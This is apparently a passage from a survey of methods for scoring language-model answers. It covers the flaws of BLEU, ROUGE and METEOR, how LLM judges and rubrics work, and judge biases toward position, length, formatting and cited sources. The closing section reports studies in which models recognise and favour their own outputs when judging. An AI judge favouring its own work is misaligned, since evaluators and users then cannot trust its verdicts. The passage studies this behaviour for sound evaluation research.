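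A single wrong word also affects the score less as the answer gets longer. If a candidate copies the 11-word ibuprofen reference but writes "lowers" instead of "raises", its BLEU drops from 1 to 0.70. The same mistake in the middle of an otherwise perfect copy of a 300-word reference lowers BLEU only to 0.99. ROUGE-1 falls to 0.91 in the short text and to 0.997 in the long one. No real answer copies 300 words, but the proportions are similar when the overlap is partial, so style differences can easily hide the effect of one dangerous sentence on the score.

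This can distort other research too. Some developers of programs that detect false statements in models' answers use ROUGE to decide which answers are wrong when testing their programs. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that such programs looked much better under this method than when the decision was made by an LLM judge that had been checked against human judgments.

### Length

Suppose an expert's reference has 50 words, and a model writes an answer of 300 words that includes every word of the reference. Recall is 1, because nothing is missing. Unigram precision is 50/300, or 0.17, and the F1 used for ROUGE-1 is

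2 × 0.17 × 1 / (0.17 + 1) = 0.29

Before the penalty for fragmentation, the METEOR score is

10 × 0.17 × 1 / (1 + 9 × 0.17) = 0.67

These are upper limits for any 300-word answer to this question, even if the other 250 words are correct and useful. The fragmentation penalty can reduce the METEOR score to 0.33 if the matching words are scattered through the answer. BLEU with all four n-gram lengths can't exceed 0.16, and it reaches that only if the answer quotes the whole reference word for word.

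The next table gives the limits for other lengths. Every word of the 25-word answer is in the reference, so its precision is 1. It misses half of the 50-word reference, and BLEU multiplies its score by a brevity penalty of e^(1 - 50/25), or 0.37.

| Length of answer (reference: 50 words) | BLEU-1 | ROUGE-1 recall | ROUGE-1 F1 | METEOR before penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 words | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
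| 50 words | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 words | 0.50 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| 300 words | 0.17 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.67 |

The shortest answer, at 25 words, has a higher limit on BLEU-1 and ROUGE-1 F1 than the longest, at 300 words, but a lower limit on METEOR and ROUGE-1 recall. If one model writes briefly and another writes at length, a researcher can reverse their ranking by choosing a different metric, or by reporting ROUGE as recall instead of F1. Doctors' replies in online forums are often brief, while language models tend to add warnings and alternatives unless prompted not to. With a brief reference, each correct addition lowers the model's BLEU and ROUGE F1, and also lowers its METEOR, but more slowly.

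A reference much longer than the answer causes the opposite problem. If every word of a 50-word answer came from a 300-word reference, the brevity penalty alone would reduce BLEU to 0.007. ROUGE-1 F1 would again be 0.29, because F1 weights precision and recall equally, and METEOR would be 0.18 before its penalty.

### How a copied question beat a working system

These effects undermined a public ranking of question-answering systems. *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (Krishna, Roy and Iyyer, 2021) used ELI5, a collection of questions and answers from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". The questions ask for a paragraph of explanation, for example of how jellyfish manage without brains. The KILT leaderboard ranked systems partly by their ROUGE-L scores against the Reddit answers, about 12 per question. The researchers built a system that looked up Wikipedia passages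 and wrote an answer from them, and it took first place.

They then scored texts that made no attempt to answer the question. One was the question itself, copied five times. Another was a Reddit answer to a randomly chosen question from the training data. They also took the longest human answer to each question and scored it against the other human answers. The results on the 1,507 validation questions were:

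| Text | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| RAG, an earlier retrieval system | 16.1 |
| Human answer to a random training question | 16.2 |
| BART + DPR, another retrieval system | 18.5 |
| The question, copied five times | 20.0 |
| Longest human answer to the question | 21.2 |
| The new system | 24.4 |

The copied question scored higher than both earlier systems and close to the human answers. On the separate test set it scored 16.9, above RAG but slightly below BART + DPR. The new system scored higher than the human answers, but volunteers preferred the human answer in 68% of 203 ratings and the system's in 14%, with ties in the rest. For each rating, Krishna and colleagues showed them a question with the system's answer and the longest human answer, in random order. When the researchers changed a setting to make the system's wording more varied, the figures were 72% and 17%.

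Most of the volunteers were graduate students in computer science. They often didn't know the subject and spent about two minutes on each pair, so their ratings are a weak guide to technical accuracy. But they didn't need expertise to notice the main fault they described, which was that one answer went off topic, though both were often fluent.

The human answers were at some disadvantage on ROUGE-L. Reddit users can read earlier replies before they write, and may avoid repeating them. Each human answer also had one fewer reference to match than the system's answer, because it couldn't serve as its own reference. These disadvantages might explain part of the gap between 21.2 and 24.4, but not why a copied question scored 20.0.

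Copying the question works because people tend to repeat its key terms in their answers. Further copies help because ROUGE-L counts matching words in order, and each copy repeats the same terms later in the text. Length alone had less effect. Cutting the system's answers to the first tenth, about 18 tokens (words or pieces of words), lowered ROUGE-L from 24.4 to 17.4, and repeating that tenth ten times to restore the original length raised it only to 18.2. The first half of each answer scored 23.4, so the second half, where the answers were most likely to ramble, still added a point.

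The scores could also be badly wrong on individual questions. On a question about protecting electronics from solar flares, a human answer that explained how to seal a metal container scored 18.6, while an unrelated answer about "fast lanes" and "slow lanes" scored 19.4.

In another experiment, ROUGE-L scores were consistent with the volunteers' judgments. When the researchers replaced the Wikipedia passages with random ones, the ROUGE-L score fell only from 24.4 to 24.2. The volunteers preferred the answers written from relevant passages in 40% of cases and those written from random passages in 33%. Both results suggested that the system was not using the passages it retrieved.

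### Small gaps and unstable rankings

The 2021 system rambled and repeated itself, which current models rarely do in a short answer. The five models in *RECOM* are also small by current standards, but they write fluently and usually stay on topic. The metrics hardly distinguished between them. BLEU-1 ranged from 21.1 to 22.6 across the models, while every model's real answers scored at least four points above the average for shuffled ones. Any two models differed in BLEU-1 by less than 0.14 standard deviations, which researchers usually treat as negligible.

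ROUGE-L showed somewhat larger differences, but the order depended on how the researchers combined the scores from a question's many replies.

| Model | Words per answer | BLEU-1, best match | BLEU-4, best match | ROUGE-L, best match | ROUGE-L, average over replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon3-10B | 15.1 | 22.6 | 3.7 | 21.8 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.9 | 22.1 | 3.8 | 21.1 | 5.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 27.3 | 21.7 | 2.7 | 18.1 | 6.4 |
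| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.8 | 22.0 | 2.5 | 17.4 | 6.6 |
| Granite3.1-8B | 32.4 | 21.1 | 2.3 | 16.7 | 6.2 |

Qwen ranks second on ROUGE-L when only the best-matching comment counts, and last when all comments count equally. Llama moves from fourth to first. The likely reason is the length of their answers. When asked which app or site it had used just before Reddit, Qwen replied, "I was on Facebook." A reply that short can match one person's comment almost exactly and share no words with the rest. A 30-word answer seldom matches any comment closely, but it shares a few words with most of them.

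Length also explains most of the differences between models on BERTScore. BERTScore precision seemed to separate the models best, with a gap of 0.63 standard deviations between the highest- and lowest-scoring models. The gap fell to 0.09 after Krishnappa and colleagues adjusted for the number of words in each answer.

These results can't establish which ranking is right, because the study had no human ratings. The models may be about equally good, since three LLM judges didn't separate them clearly either. AskReddit invites jokes and anecdotes, so its replies vary more than expert answers would. But the table shows that a researcher could honestly report either Falcon or Llama as the best of the five on ROUGE-L.

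The choice of reference has an even larger effect on the size of the scores. The earlier Reddit study used a single reference per question, a Llama-3.1-8B summary of the replies, and its BLEU-1 scores ranged from 0.6 to 7.6. Both studies tested Mistral, whose score rose from 6.2 to 21.7, and Llama, whose score rose from 7.6 to 22.0. Many of the summaries were longer than the answers, which had to stay under 50 words, so the brevity penalty probably explains part of the increase. The larger number of references probably explains much of the rest. In both studies Llama scored higher than Mistral on BLEU-1 and lower on ROUGE-L, so completely changing the references did not remove the disagreement between the metrics.

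### When overlap metrics are useful

Overlap metrics take little compute, give repeatable scores, and can distinguish relevant answers from irrelevant ones on average. In *RECOM*, every model's real answers scored higher than its shuffled answers on every version of BLEU and ROUGE. The metrics are therefore useful for detecting when a model has started to produce empty, garbled or off-topic text.

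Under favourable conditions, BLEU can predict which answer a user prefers almost as well as a reward model, which is a language model trained to predict human preferences. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested this on about 900 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, excluding ties. With five references per question, all written by language models, BLEU picked the preferred answer 74.2% of the time. Always picking the longer answer would have been right 65.1% of the time, and two reward models reached 76.7% and 77.6%. The fastest version of BLEU took 0.0008 seconds per example, compared with 0.073 for the larger reward model.

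This is a surprisingly good result for a method that only counts words. One of the examples suggests why. A user asked for the world's population in 2000, in both Ukrainian and English. The better answer had the correct figure of 6.1 billion and a heading for each language, as did the reference. When a question has a definite answer and a requested format, matching n-grams can reflect correctness.

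Agreement depended on which model wrote the references. A single reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o was enough for more than 72% agreement, but references from a very small Qwen model gave 60.9%, worse than always picking the longer answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro is much stronger than that Qwen model, but its references were 4.5 times as long as the answers, and agreement was only 69.5%. Across reference models, the correlation between agreement and the difference in length was -0.78. BLEU also did poorly on mathematics and reasoning, where the same result can be written in many ways. The users were members of the public, and their preferences may differ from an expert's. The conversations date from 2023 or earlier, when the models in a pair probably differed more in quality than leading models do now.

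Several references help most when they cover different good answers and are about as long as the answers being tested. In *References Matter*, rankings generally became more stable as references were added, but ROUGE scored against the best-matching reference needed five to ten references to be as stable as BERTScore with one. Extra references also brought the scores closer to human ratings for 16 older summarisation systems. For four recent language models, they made no difference or slightly reduced agreement with human ratings, perhaps because the summaries were all good and differed in ways that counting shared words doesn't capture. Even with about 12 human answers per question in ELI5, a copy of the question scored almost as high as a human answer. For expert questions, each additional reference also takes more of a specialist's time.

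## How an LLM judge scores an answer

An LLM judge is usually an ordinary chat model given written instructions. For each question, a program fills a template with the question, the candidate answer and any supporting material, sends it to the model, and searches the reply for a verdict in a fixed format. Papers usually report the average of these verdicts over all questions. The procedure does not count the words an answer shares with a reference answer, so the score depends on the instructions in the prompt and how well the model can assess the answer.

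### From the prompt to a number

*TrustJudge* (2025), a study of inconsistent verdicts, uses a typical prompt for comparing two answers. Under this prompt, the model must act as an impartial judge and consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. It must write a short explanation, then give its verdict in square brackets (A or B for the better answer, C for a tie). Only accuracy is about whether the content is right, so a judge could follow these instructions and still prefer a detailed answer that contains a mistake.

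The explanation comes first because a language model writes its reply piece by piece, and each piece depends on the text before it. An explanation can therefore affect only a verdict that follows it. The program then reads only the letter in brackets.

Much of this procedure comes from two 2023 papers. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues wanted to compare chatbots on open-ended questions, for which they considered BLEU and ROUGE ineffective. They had GPT-4 and other models grade single answers or choose between two, with or without a reference. In *G-EVAL*, Liu, Iter and colleagues had a model grade summaries and dialogue without a reference, one quality at a time. Their prompt describes the task and defines the quality, for example coherence on a scale from 1 to 5. The model uses this to write a list of evaluation steps, such as identifying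 an article's main points and checking whether the summary presents them in a logical order. The researchers add these steps to the prompt, and the model fills in a form with a grade.

Liu and colleagues noticed that models nearly always gave whole numbers, even when the prompt asked for decimals, and that one grade often dominated. Many answers therefore tied. Their solution uses the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible next piece of text before it writes one. The score is the average of the possible grades, weighted by these probabilities:

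score = p(1) × 1 + p(2) × 2 + ... + p(5) × 5

Suppose the model assigns probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 to the grades 3, 4 and 5. The score is 0.2 × 3 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 5, or 4.1. For another answer, the probabilities might be 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, which gives 3.7. The most likely grade is 4 in both cases, so a program that used only the written grade would probably record a tie.

GPT-4's probabilities were not available at the time, so Liu and colleagues asked it for each grade 20 times and used the frequencies as estimates. On a set of news summaries, weighting the grades by probability raised the Spearman correlation with human ratings from 0.35 to 0.40 for GPT-3.5, but only from 0.50 to 0.51 for GPT-4. Kendall's tau fell for GPT-4, which they attribute to how that measure handles ties.

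### One answer, two answers or several

*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three protocols by how many answers the judge receives at once. In pointwise judging, the judge receives one answer and returns a grade or a label such as "correct". In pairwise judging, it receives two and returns a preference. In listwise judging, it receives several and returns a ranking or a set of scores.

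Pointwise judging needs fewer replies from the judge than comparing every pair when there are more than three systems to test. Ahrens and colleagues had seven systems and 417 electrocardiography questions, so one grade per answer required 2,919 replies. Comparing all 21 pairs of systems on every question would have taken 8,757. That number doubles if the judge sees each pair in both orders, a common precaution because the order can change the verdict. Zheng and colleagues counted a win only when the judge preferred the same answer both times, and otherwise recorded a tie.

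Pointwise grades may not separate answers of similar quality. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judges on answers to 5,000 prompts. The judges gave each answer one overall grade, without a reference. The grades varied when the same judge graded the same answer again, and they bunched near the top of the scale. Most answers look good in isolation, and a second answer gives the judge something to compare the first with.

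Pairwise verdicts are usually summarized as a win rate, the share of comparisons a model wins, which depends on the opponents. A model whose answers would harm a patient can still win every comparison if the other answers are worse. A pointwise label of "correct" or "incorrect" is more informative for a developer deciding whether a medical model is safe to use.

Listwise judging needs only one reply per question, but the prompt can become very long. One dataset used by Chen and colleagues contains four scientific surveys on each topic. The surveys average almost 29,000 tokens, so a prompt that includes all four has about 115,000.

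### Overall grades and rubrics

A judge that gives a single overall grade has to decide how to weigh accuracy against completeness or clarity. A rubric sets these weights in advance. In a points rubric, the judge decides separately whether the answer meets each criterion. Criteria that describe faults have negative points. To get the score, a program adds up the points for the criteria met and divides the sum by the total of the rubric's positive points.

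The patient on warfarin can serve as a constructed illustration. Suppose a doctor writes three criteria:

- The answer advises against ibuprofen: +5
- It gives the risk of bleeding as the reason: +3
- It recommends a painkiller that raises this risk: -4

An answer that said "avoid ibuprofen and take naproxen instead" would meet the first criterion and also the last, because naproxen is an NSAID too. It would score (5 - 4)/8, or 0.125. The table applies the same rubric to the earlier answers. The marks are what a judge with basic knowledge of these drugs should give, not the output of a real model.

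| Answer | Criteria met | Rubric score | ROUGE-1 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer ("take ibuprofen because it lowers...") | -4 | -0.5 | 0.82 |
| Close paraphrase | +5, +3 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Free answer (paracetamol instead of NSAIDs) | +5, +3 | 1 | 0 |
| "avoid ibuprofen and take naproxen instead" | +5, -4 | 0.125 | 0.24 |

The rubric reverses the overlap ranking of the first two answers because all three criteria depend on the words "take" and "lowers". The free answer gets full marks only if the judge identifies ibuprofen as an NSAID. A judge that doesn't might not award the first five points and might miss the danger in the naproxen answer.

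Some rubrics use labels instead of points, so researchers need a rule for converting the labels into a score. *EmbGen* (Lenin, Nicastro and colleagues, 2026), which trained small models on specialist documents, counted an answer as correct only if a judge rated its factual accuracy as strong and its completeness as at least adequate. An accurate but very incomplete answer fails under this rule, but would get a middling score if the two ratings were averaged. Two studies that use different rules could therefore report different winners from the same labels.

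Detailed instructions can bring a judge's grades much closer to a human's. *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026), a review of LLM judges in healthcare, describes a test in which GPT-4o graded medical answers on six qualities, including relevance and completeness. With the initial prompt, its grades differed from a clinician's by an average of 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 3. Adding graded examples reduced the difference to 0.94, and written scoring guidelines reduced it to 0.62. The test had only 94 sets of answers and compared GPT-4o with only one clinician, so the guidelines may have partly taught it that clinician's habits.

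Rubrics don't help with every task. Chen and colleagues measured how often judges reproduced expert verdicts on long texts. On Chinese research reports, a rubric raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 38% to 69% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's from 59% to 72%. When the judges chose which of two medical reviews showed more insight, the rubric lowered DeepSeek's accuracy from 46% to 39%. Insight is probably harder to define in a rubric than the quality of a research report, and a judge that closely follows a poor rubric may do worse than one with no rubric.

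### What the judge relies on

An LLM judge can decide whether an answer is right by using what it learned in training, comparing the answer with any reference or source passage in the prompt, or relying on how fluent, well organised and confident the answer is. Answers with these qualities are often correct, but the qualities are a poor guide on expert questions, where a wrong answer can be just as fluent.

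An LLM judge is much more accurate when given the knowledge it lacks. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) measured balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on good items and on faulty ones, where guessing gives 0.5. On a set of 500 pairs, a judge reached 0.645 without help, 0.852 with the relevant background knowledge, and 0.919 with a reference answer instead. The reference helped more partly because the correct answers in this set repeated it, so the judge only had to notice the match.

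A reference is less certain to help the judge when the question is open, because a long answer rarely repeats it. When the same study gave a judge reference summaries while it looked for errors in 310 other summaries, the judge flagged correct sentences as errors more often, although the increase was not statistically significant under one of two scoring methods. The study concludes that a reference helps when it is the only acceptable answer and harms when many others are acceptable.

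Chen and colleagues' results mostly fit this explanation. When judges had to decide whether a long piece of reasoning reached the correct final answer, a reference raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy from 60% to 89% and GPT-5.2's from 71% to 82%. When they ranked scientific surveys by structure, a reference raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 71% to 80% but lowered GPT-5.2's from 42% to 31%. The survey test covered only 41 topics, so some of these differences may be noise.

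Expert questions fall between these cases. A good answer can explain in many ways why a patient on warfarin should avoid ibuprofen, but it can't recommend ibuprofen. A reference-guided judge must therefore separate the facts that every good answer must agree with from the details that one expert happened to include. *GPBam* (2026), a test based on German public-law exams, checks whether judges can do something like this. Its three judges grade each essay against a reference solution and also grade three control texts: the reference solution itself, the solution to a different case, and a text that only repeats the facts of the case. A sound judge should give the first a high mark and the other two low marks. The last control resembles the copied question that scored well on ROUGE-L.

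### Questions the judge cannot answer

Checking an answer is often easier than producing one, so a judge might be able to grade answers that it couldn't have written. But the answer it is grading can mislead it. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 sometimes accepted wrong answers to elementary maths problems that it could solve when asked separately. With the ordinary prompt, it failed in 14 of 20 gradings. Telling it to solve the problem before grading reduced the failures to six, but it often copied the mistake from the answer it was grading. The researchers then had it solve the problem without seeing the answers and put its solution in the judging prompt as a reference, which reduced the failures to three.

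The method works only if the judge's own solution is right. One question in Zheng and colleagues' set asked for the area of a triangle, and the model-written reference contained a sign error and gave 0 instead of 3. A judge that graded against this reference would mark every correct answer wrong.

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick et al., 2025) tested how much LLM judges depend on their own ability to answer the questions. Finance specialists wrote 160 business and finance questions with reference answers, which colleagues checked. The study also used maths and reasoning questions from Zheng et al.'s set, with corrected references. Human graders marked 1,200 model answers as correct or incorrect. Five models answered the same questions and then judged the answers with no reference, with their own answer as the reference, or with the human reference. The table shows the agreement (Cohen's kappa)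 between these judges and the human graders on which of two answers was more correct.

| Judge | Judge had answered correctly: no reference | Judge had answered correctly: human reference | Judge had answered wrongly: no reference | Judge had answered wrongly: own answer as reference | Judge had answered wrongly: human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
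| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 | 0.91 | -0.08 | -0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Without a reference, every judge did worse on questions it had answered wrongly, and Phi-4 did no better than chance. Its own wrong answer never helped as a reference. A program that chose whichever answer had the higher METEOR score against the human reference reached a kappa of 0.28 over all the questions, while GPT-4o reached 0.30 on the questions it couldn't answer. The two figures cover different questions, but they suggest that a judge without the necessary knowledge may do little better than a program that counts words against a good reference.

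The human reference restored most of the agreement, and a good reference mattered more than a strong judge. The small Qwen model with a good reference reached an F1 of 0.85 on these comparisons, slightly above GPT-4o's 0.82 without a reference. GPT-4o's answers worked about as well as human references once people had checked that they were correct. Subtly wrong references made judges reject correct answers, and sometimes made judging worse than an unrelated reference or no reference did. GPT-4o occasionally detected such an error and disregarded the reference, but the other judges did not.

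The experiment probably overstates how much a reference helps. The human graders used the same reference as the judge and were told to treat it as correct even if they found a mistake. Many of the questions also had a definite result, such as a ratio or an expense. A reference covers less of what the judge needs to grade an answer to an open medical question.

Badshah and Sajjad (2024), in *Reference-Guided Verdict*, also found that judges given a reference graded accurately even when they had answered the question wrongly, but the questions had short factual answers. Newer models can answer many more questions than the models in Krumdick and colleagues' table, so the gap should now affect fewer questions, mainly the hardest ones, which specialist tests are often meant to include. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), eight language models sat part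 of the Thai bar exam before grading essays from it, and scored within the range of 42 law students. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) reports that three models scored 70 to 74 points on the knowledge test of a Polish procurement law exam, where the examiners expected more than 90%. It also reports that a model's grades for written work differed substantially from the examiners'. Missing knowledge may have caused the difference, but the judge may also have applied different standards.

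Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. *GPBam* takes the median of three judges from different developers, which limits the effect of one that is unusually strict or generous. But *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that the median of three LLM judges never beat the best single judge on any of its datasets, and trailed it by up to 12.8 percentage points. The comparison favours the single judge, because the study picked the best one using the same data. Shared errors are still a likely reason the median did no better. On HealthBench, a set of health questions, a cheaper grading model made 92 errors, and the three LLM judges made the same errors in 55.8% of their verdicts on those cases, compared with the 27.5% expected if their errors were independent.

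Researchers can also have experts grade a sample of the answers, measure the judge's errors on it, and correct the average accordingly. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no such correction can reduce the number of expert labels needed by more than half.

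## Known biases of LLM judges

An LLM judge is biased when something that doesn't affect an answer's quality changes its grade. Averaging over many questions does not remove a bias that always favours the same kind of answer. For example, a judge might give an answer about ibuprofen 3 points out of 5, then 4 when someone splits the same words into a bulleted list. The extra point is a bias unless the list makes the advice easier to follow. An extra point for adding a safe dose of paracetamol would not be a bias, because the patient can use that information.

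Researchers cannot distinguish these two cases using a judge's average grades. To isolate a bias, they have to change one feature of an answer while keeping its content constant, or give the same answer to different judges.

### Position

The clearest test for bias is to show a judge the same two answers in both orders. If it picks the first position both times, or the second both times, at least one of its verdicts must be wrong. Zheng and colleagues used this test in 2023, and newer judges still often fail it.

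In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), Zarei, Chang and colleagues had four judges compare summaries of almost equal length, drawn from 200 Guardian science articles. The judges had to pick a winner. Swapping the order of the summaries reversed between 24% and 53% of the verdicts, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. Among lighter judges, *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports inconsistent verdicts on 25% of pairs for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 76% for Llama 3 8B.

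The favoured position depended mostly on the layout. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 picked the first summary both times in 52% of pairs and the second both times in 1%. When the article came last, the figures were 7% and 26%. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article.

A fixed order can therefore decide a comparison. Suppose two models write equally good summaries, and a researcher always shows the judge the article, then model X's summary, then the other model's. DeepSeek would prefer X's summary in about 76% of pairs, made up of the 52% in which it always picks whichever summary comes first and half of those it judges consistently. Randomizing the order would remove X's advantage on average, but the verdicts decided by position would still be noise.

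The same judge can favour the first position in one study and the second in another. In *BayesJudge* (2026), GPT-4o-mini's verdict depended on the order for 329 pairs of summaries, and for 273 of those pairs it picked whichever summary came second both times. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the same model preferred the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. Knowing which position a judge usually favours is therefore not enough to correct for position bias.

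Some leading judges now show almost no overall preference for the first or second answer, at least on short chatbot answers. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers with human preferences. They showed each pair of answers in both orders and measured how far the first-listed answer's win rate was from 50%. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, but 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for the small Qwen 3 8B. Qwen gave nearly the same verdicts every time they repeated the test, so repeatability doesn't show that a judge is fair. The researchers switched off the reasoning that several of these models normally do before answering, which may have changed the results.

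A small overall lean toward one position can also hide many reversals. If a judge sees 100 pairs in both orders and picks the first answer both times on 20 pairs and the second answer both times on another 20, it has no overall lean, but its verdict is arbitrary on 40 pairs. The median judge in the same study reversed 9% of its verdicts on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, a harder set in which one answer is objectively correct. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026) tested six open-weight judges on pairs of German discharge summaries and found reversal rates from 17% to 34%.

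LLM judges probably rely on the order of the texts when they cannot tell which is better. Zarei and colleagues found that swapping the order of two summaries changed verdicts most often when judges compared informativeness, which requires weighing one set of facts against another, and least often when they compared fluency. This is a problem for expert questions, where two answers usually differ in their facts.

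The standard remedy for position bias, from Zheng and colleagues, is to judge each pair of answers in both orders and record a tie when the verdicts conflict. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) measured the effect of this swap on 400 MT-Bench comparisons. Agreement with human preferences rose from 63.5% to 68.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and by 0.7 to 3 percentage points for four other judges. But on LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better and the other is superficially appealing, the swap lowered agreement for three judges by 6.5 to 11.1 points, because ties replaced correct verdicts. On MT-Bench, a prompt that combined the swap with a rubric and step-by-step reasoning did better than the swap alone for some judges, raising agreement to 71.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 58.0% to 69.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.

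Zarei and colleagues instead let the judge declare two summaries equal and had it write an analysis of each criterion before choosing. This cut disagreement between orders by 44% to 65%. However, most of the remaining verdicts were ties, and the same summary won in both orders in only 9% to 29% of comparisons. The study had no human ratings, so there was no way to check whether the ties were deserved. Grading each answer alone avoids the problem of order.

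### Length

Before Zarei and colleagues equalised the lengths of their summaries, the longer summary in a pair won 74% of the comparisons that had a winner, although winners and losers differed by only about 14 words on average. This alone is not evidence of bias, because the longer summary may have included an important finding that the shorter one left out.

Soumik separated the two explanations with a pair of tests. In 50 pairs, one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long but with no new facts, so a fair judge should call a tie. In another 25 pairs, one answer was complete and the other was the same text cut to about 40% of its length, so a fair judge should choose the complete one. The padding score is the share of verdicts for the padded answer minus the share for the original. A judge that picked the padded version in 60% of pairs, the original in 20% and a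 tie in the rest would score +0.40. The table also includes a formatting test scored in the same way.

| Judge | Padded answer over original | Formatted answer over plain text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | -0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | -0.12 | +0.68 |

All five judges chose the complete answer over the shortened one in 88% to 100% of cases. Claude and GPT-4o favoured complete answers but not padded ones, while Llama and the two Gemini models favoured both. A Gemini model wrote the padding, which may have made the Gemini judges more likely to favour it.

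Norman and colleagues found hardly any effect of length on the verdicts of their 21 judges. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict never exceeded 0.011, and they conclude that length bias has shrunk since 2023. This is a little surprising, because fuller answers are often better and should win somewhat more often. The result also comes from a single prompt and one set of questions. GPT-4o-mini had a correlation of 0.010 in that study, but it was also one of the four judges of the Guardian summaries, where the average correlation was about 0.25. Chen and colleagues point out that the usual sets for testing judges contain short answers, with a mean of 194 tokens for MT-Bench. A judge that handles these well may still favor a long medical explanation for its length.

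Evidence from medicine suggests that LLM judges are biased towards longer answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising US doctors, then had each model rank all eight answers to each question. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a ranking 1.31 places higher, after controlling for the question, the judge, the model that wrote the answer and the answer's position in the prompt. Part of this advantage is probably deserved, since longer answers may have contained more useful advice. But Ansari and colleagues also describe an experiment by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues in which long clinical answers still scored highly when paired with unrelated questions, which completeness cannot explain.

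LLM judges probably prefer longer texts because they are trained on human preferences, and people also tend to rate longer texts as better. Soumik found no prompt that reliably reduced the preference for padding in all judges. Zarei and colleagues reduced the effect of length by controlling the answers instead. They set a target length for each summary, counted the words with a program, and returned the draft to the model with the count until it came within 10% of the target. Afterwards, the longer summary won 57% of decided comparisons instead of 74%, and the average difference in length was about one word. However, rewriting can change an answer's content, so a developer who wants to know how a model answers patients needs to test the answers it would give them.

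The alternative is to correct the verdicts for length. In 2024, Dubois and colleagues introduced length-controlled win rates, which estimate how often a model would win if both answers had the same length. This method doesn't change the answers, but if a model's longer answers win because they are more complete, the correction may remove credit the model earned.

### Style and confidence

For the formatting column in the table, Soumik gave each judge two versions of the same answer, one in plain prose and one in markdown. Four of the five judges strongly preferred the markdown version. Formatting affected Claude Sonnet 4's judgments far more than padding did.

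Formatting can make an answer easier to read, so some preference for it is reasonable. Soumik had two people compare 30 of the pairs to find out how much preference is reasonable. They chose the markdown version 57% of the time, while GPT-4o chose it in 53% of these pairs and the other four judges chose it in 73% to 97%. The human figure is rough because there were only two annotators, but it is unlikely to be wrong by enough to explain a rate of 97%.

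Step-by-step reasoning before the verdict gave the most consistent improvement. It lowered the formatting score from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude. Swapping the order of the answers changed the scores by no more than 0.06, as expected, because the headings move with the answer. Soumik also recommends converting all answers to the same format before judging, which should remove the formatting difference. The five judges date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

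A judge that cannot look anything up has no sure way to distinguish a real reference from an invented one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists deference to answers that cite sources among the biases of LLM judges, but gives no experiment. A good test would add an invented reference to an answer and change nothing else. Such a reference could raise an answer's score under the rubric that Ansari and colleagues used, because two of its five criteria are how authoritative the answer's sources are and how easily a reader could verify the answer, and the judges were given only the question and the answers. A separate check that each cited work exists would prevent this more reliably than an instruction to be careful.

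Testing whether LLM judges favor a confident tone takes more care, because removing caution can make an answer worse. For example, changing "ibuprofen may raise your risk of bleeding" to "ibuprofen will make you bleed" turns a correct claim into a false one. To isolate the bias, the test must change the tone while keeping every claim equally accurate.

### Self-preference

Many studies use a judge that also wrote some of the answers, or that comes from the same developer as a model that did. According to Ansari and colleagues, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng showed in 2024 that models can recognise their own news summaries and favour them. Genovese and colleagues note earlier signs of this in Liu and colleagues' test of GPT-4, which graded summaries by its predecessor GPT-3.5 higher than summaries by people, even where human annotators preferred the human-written ones.

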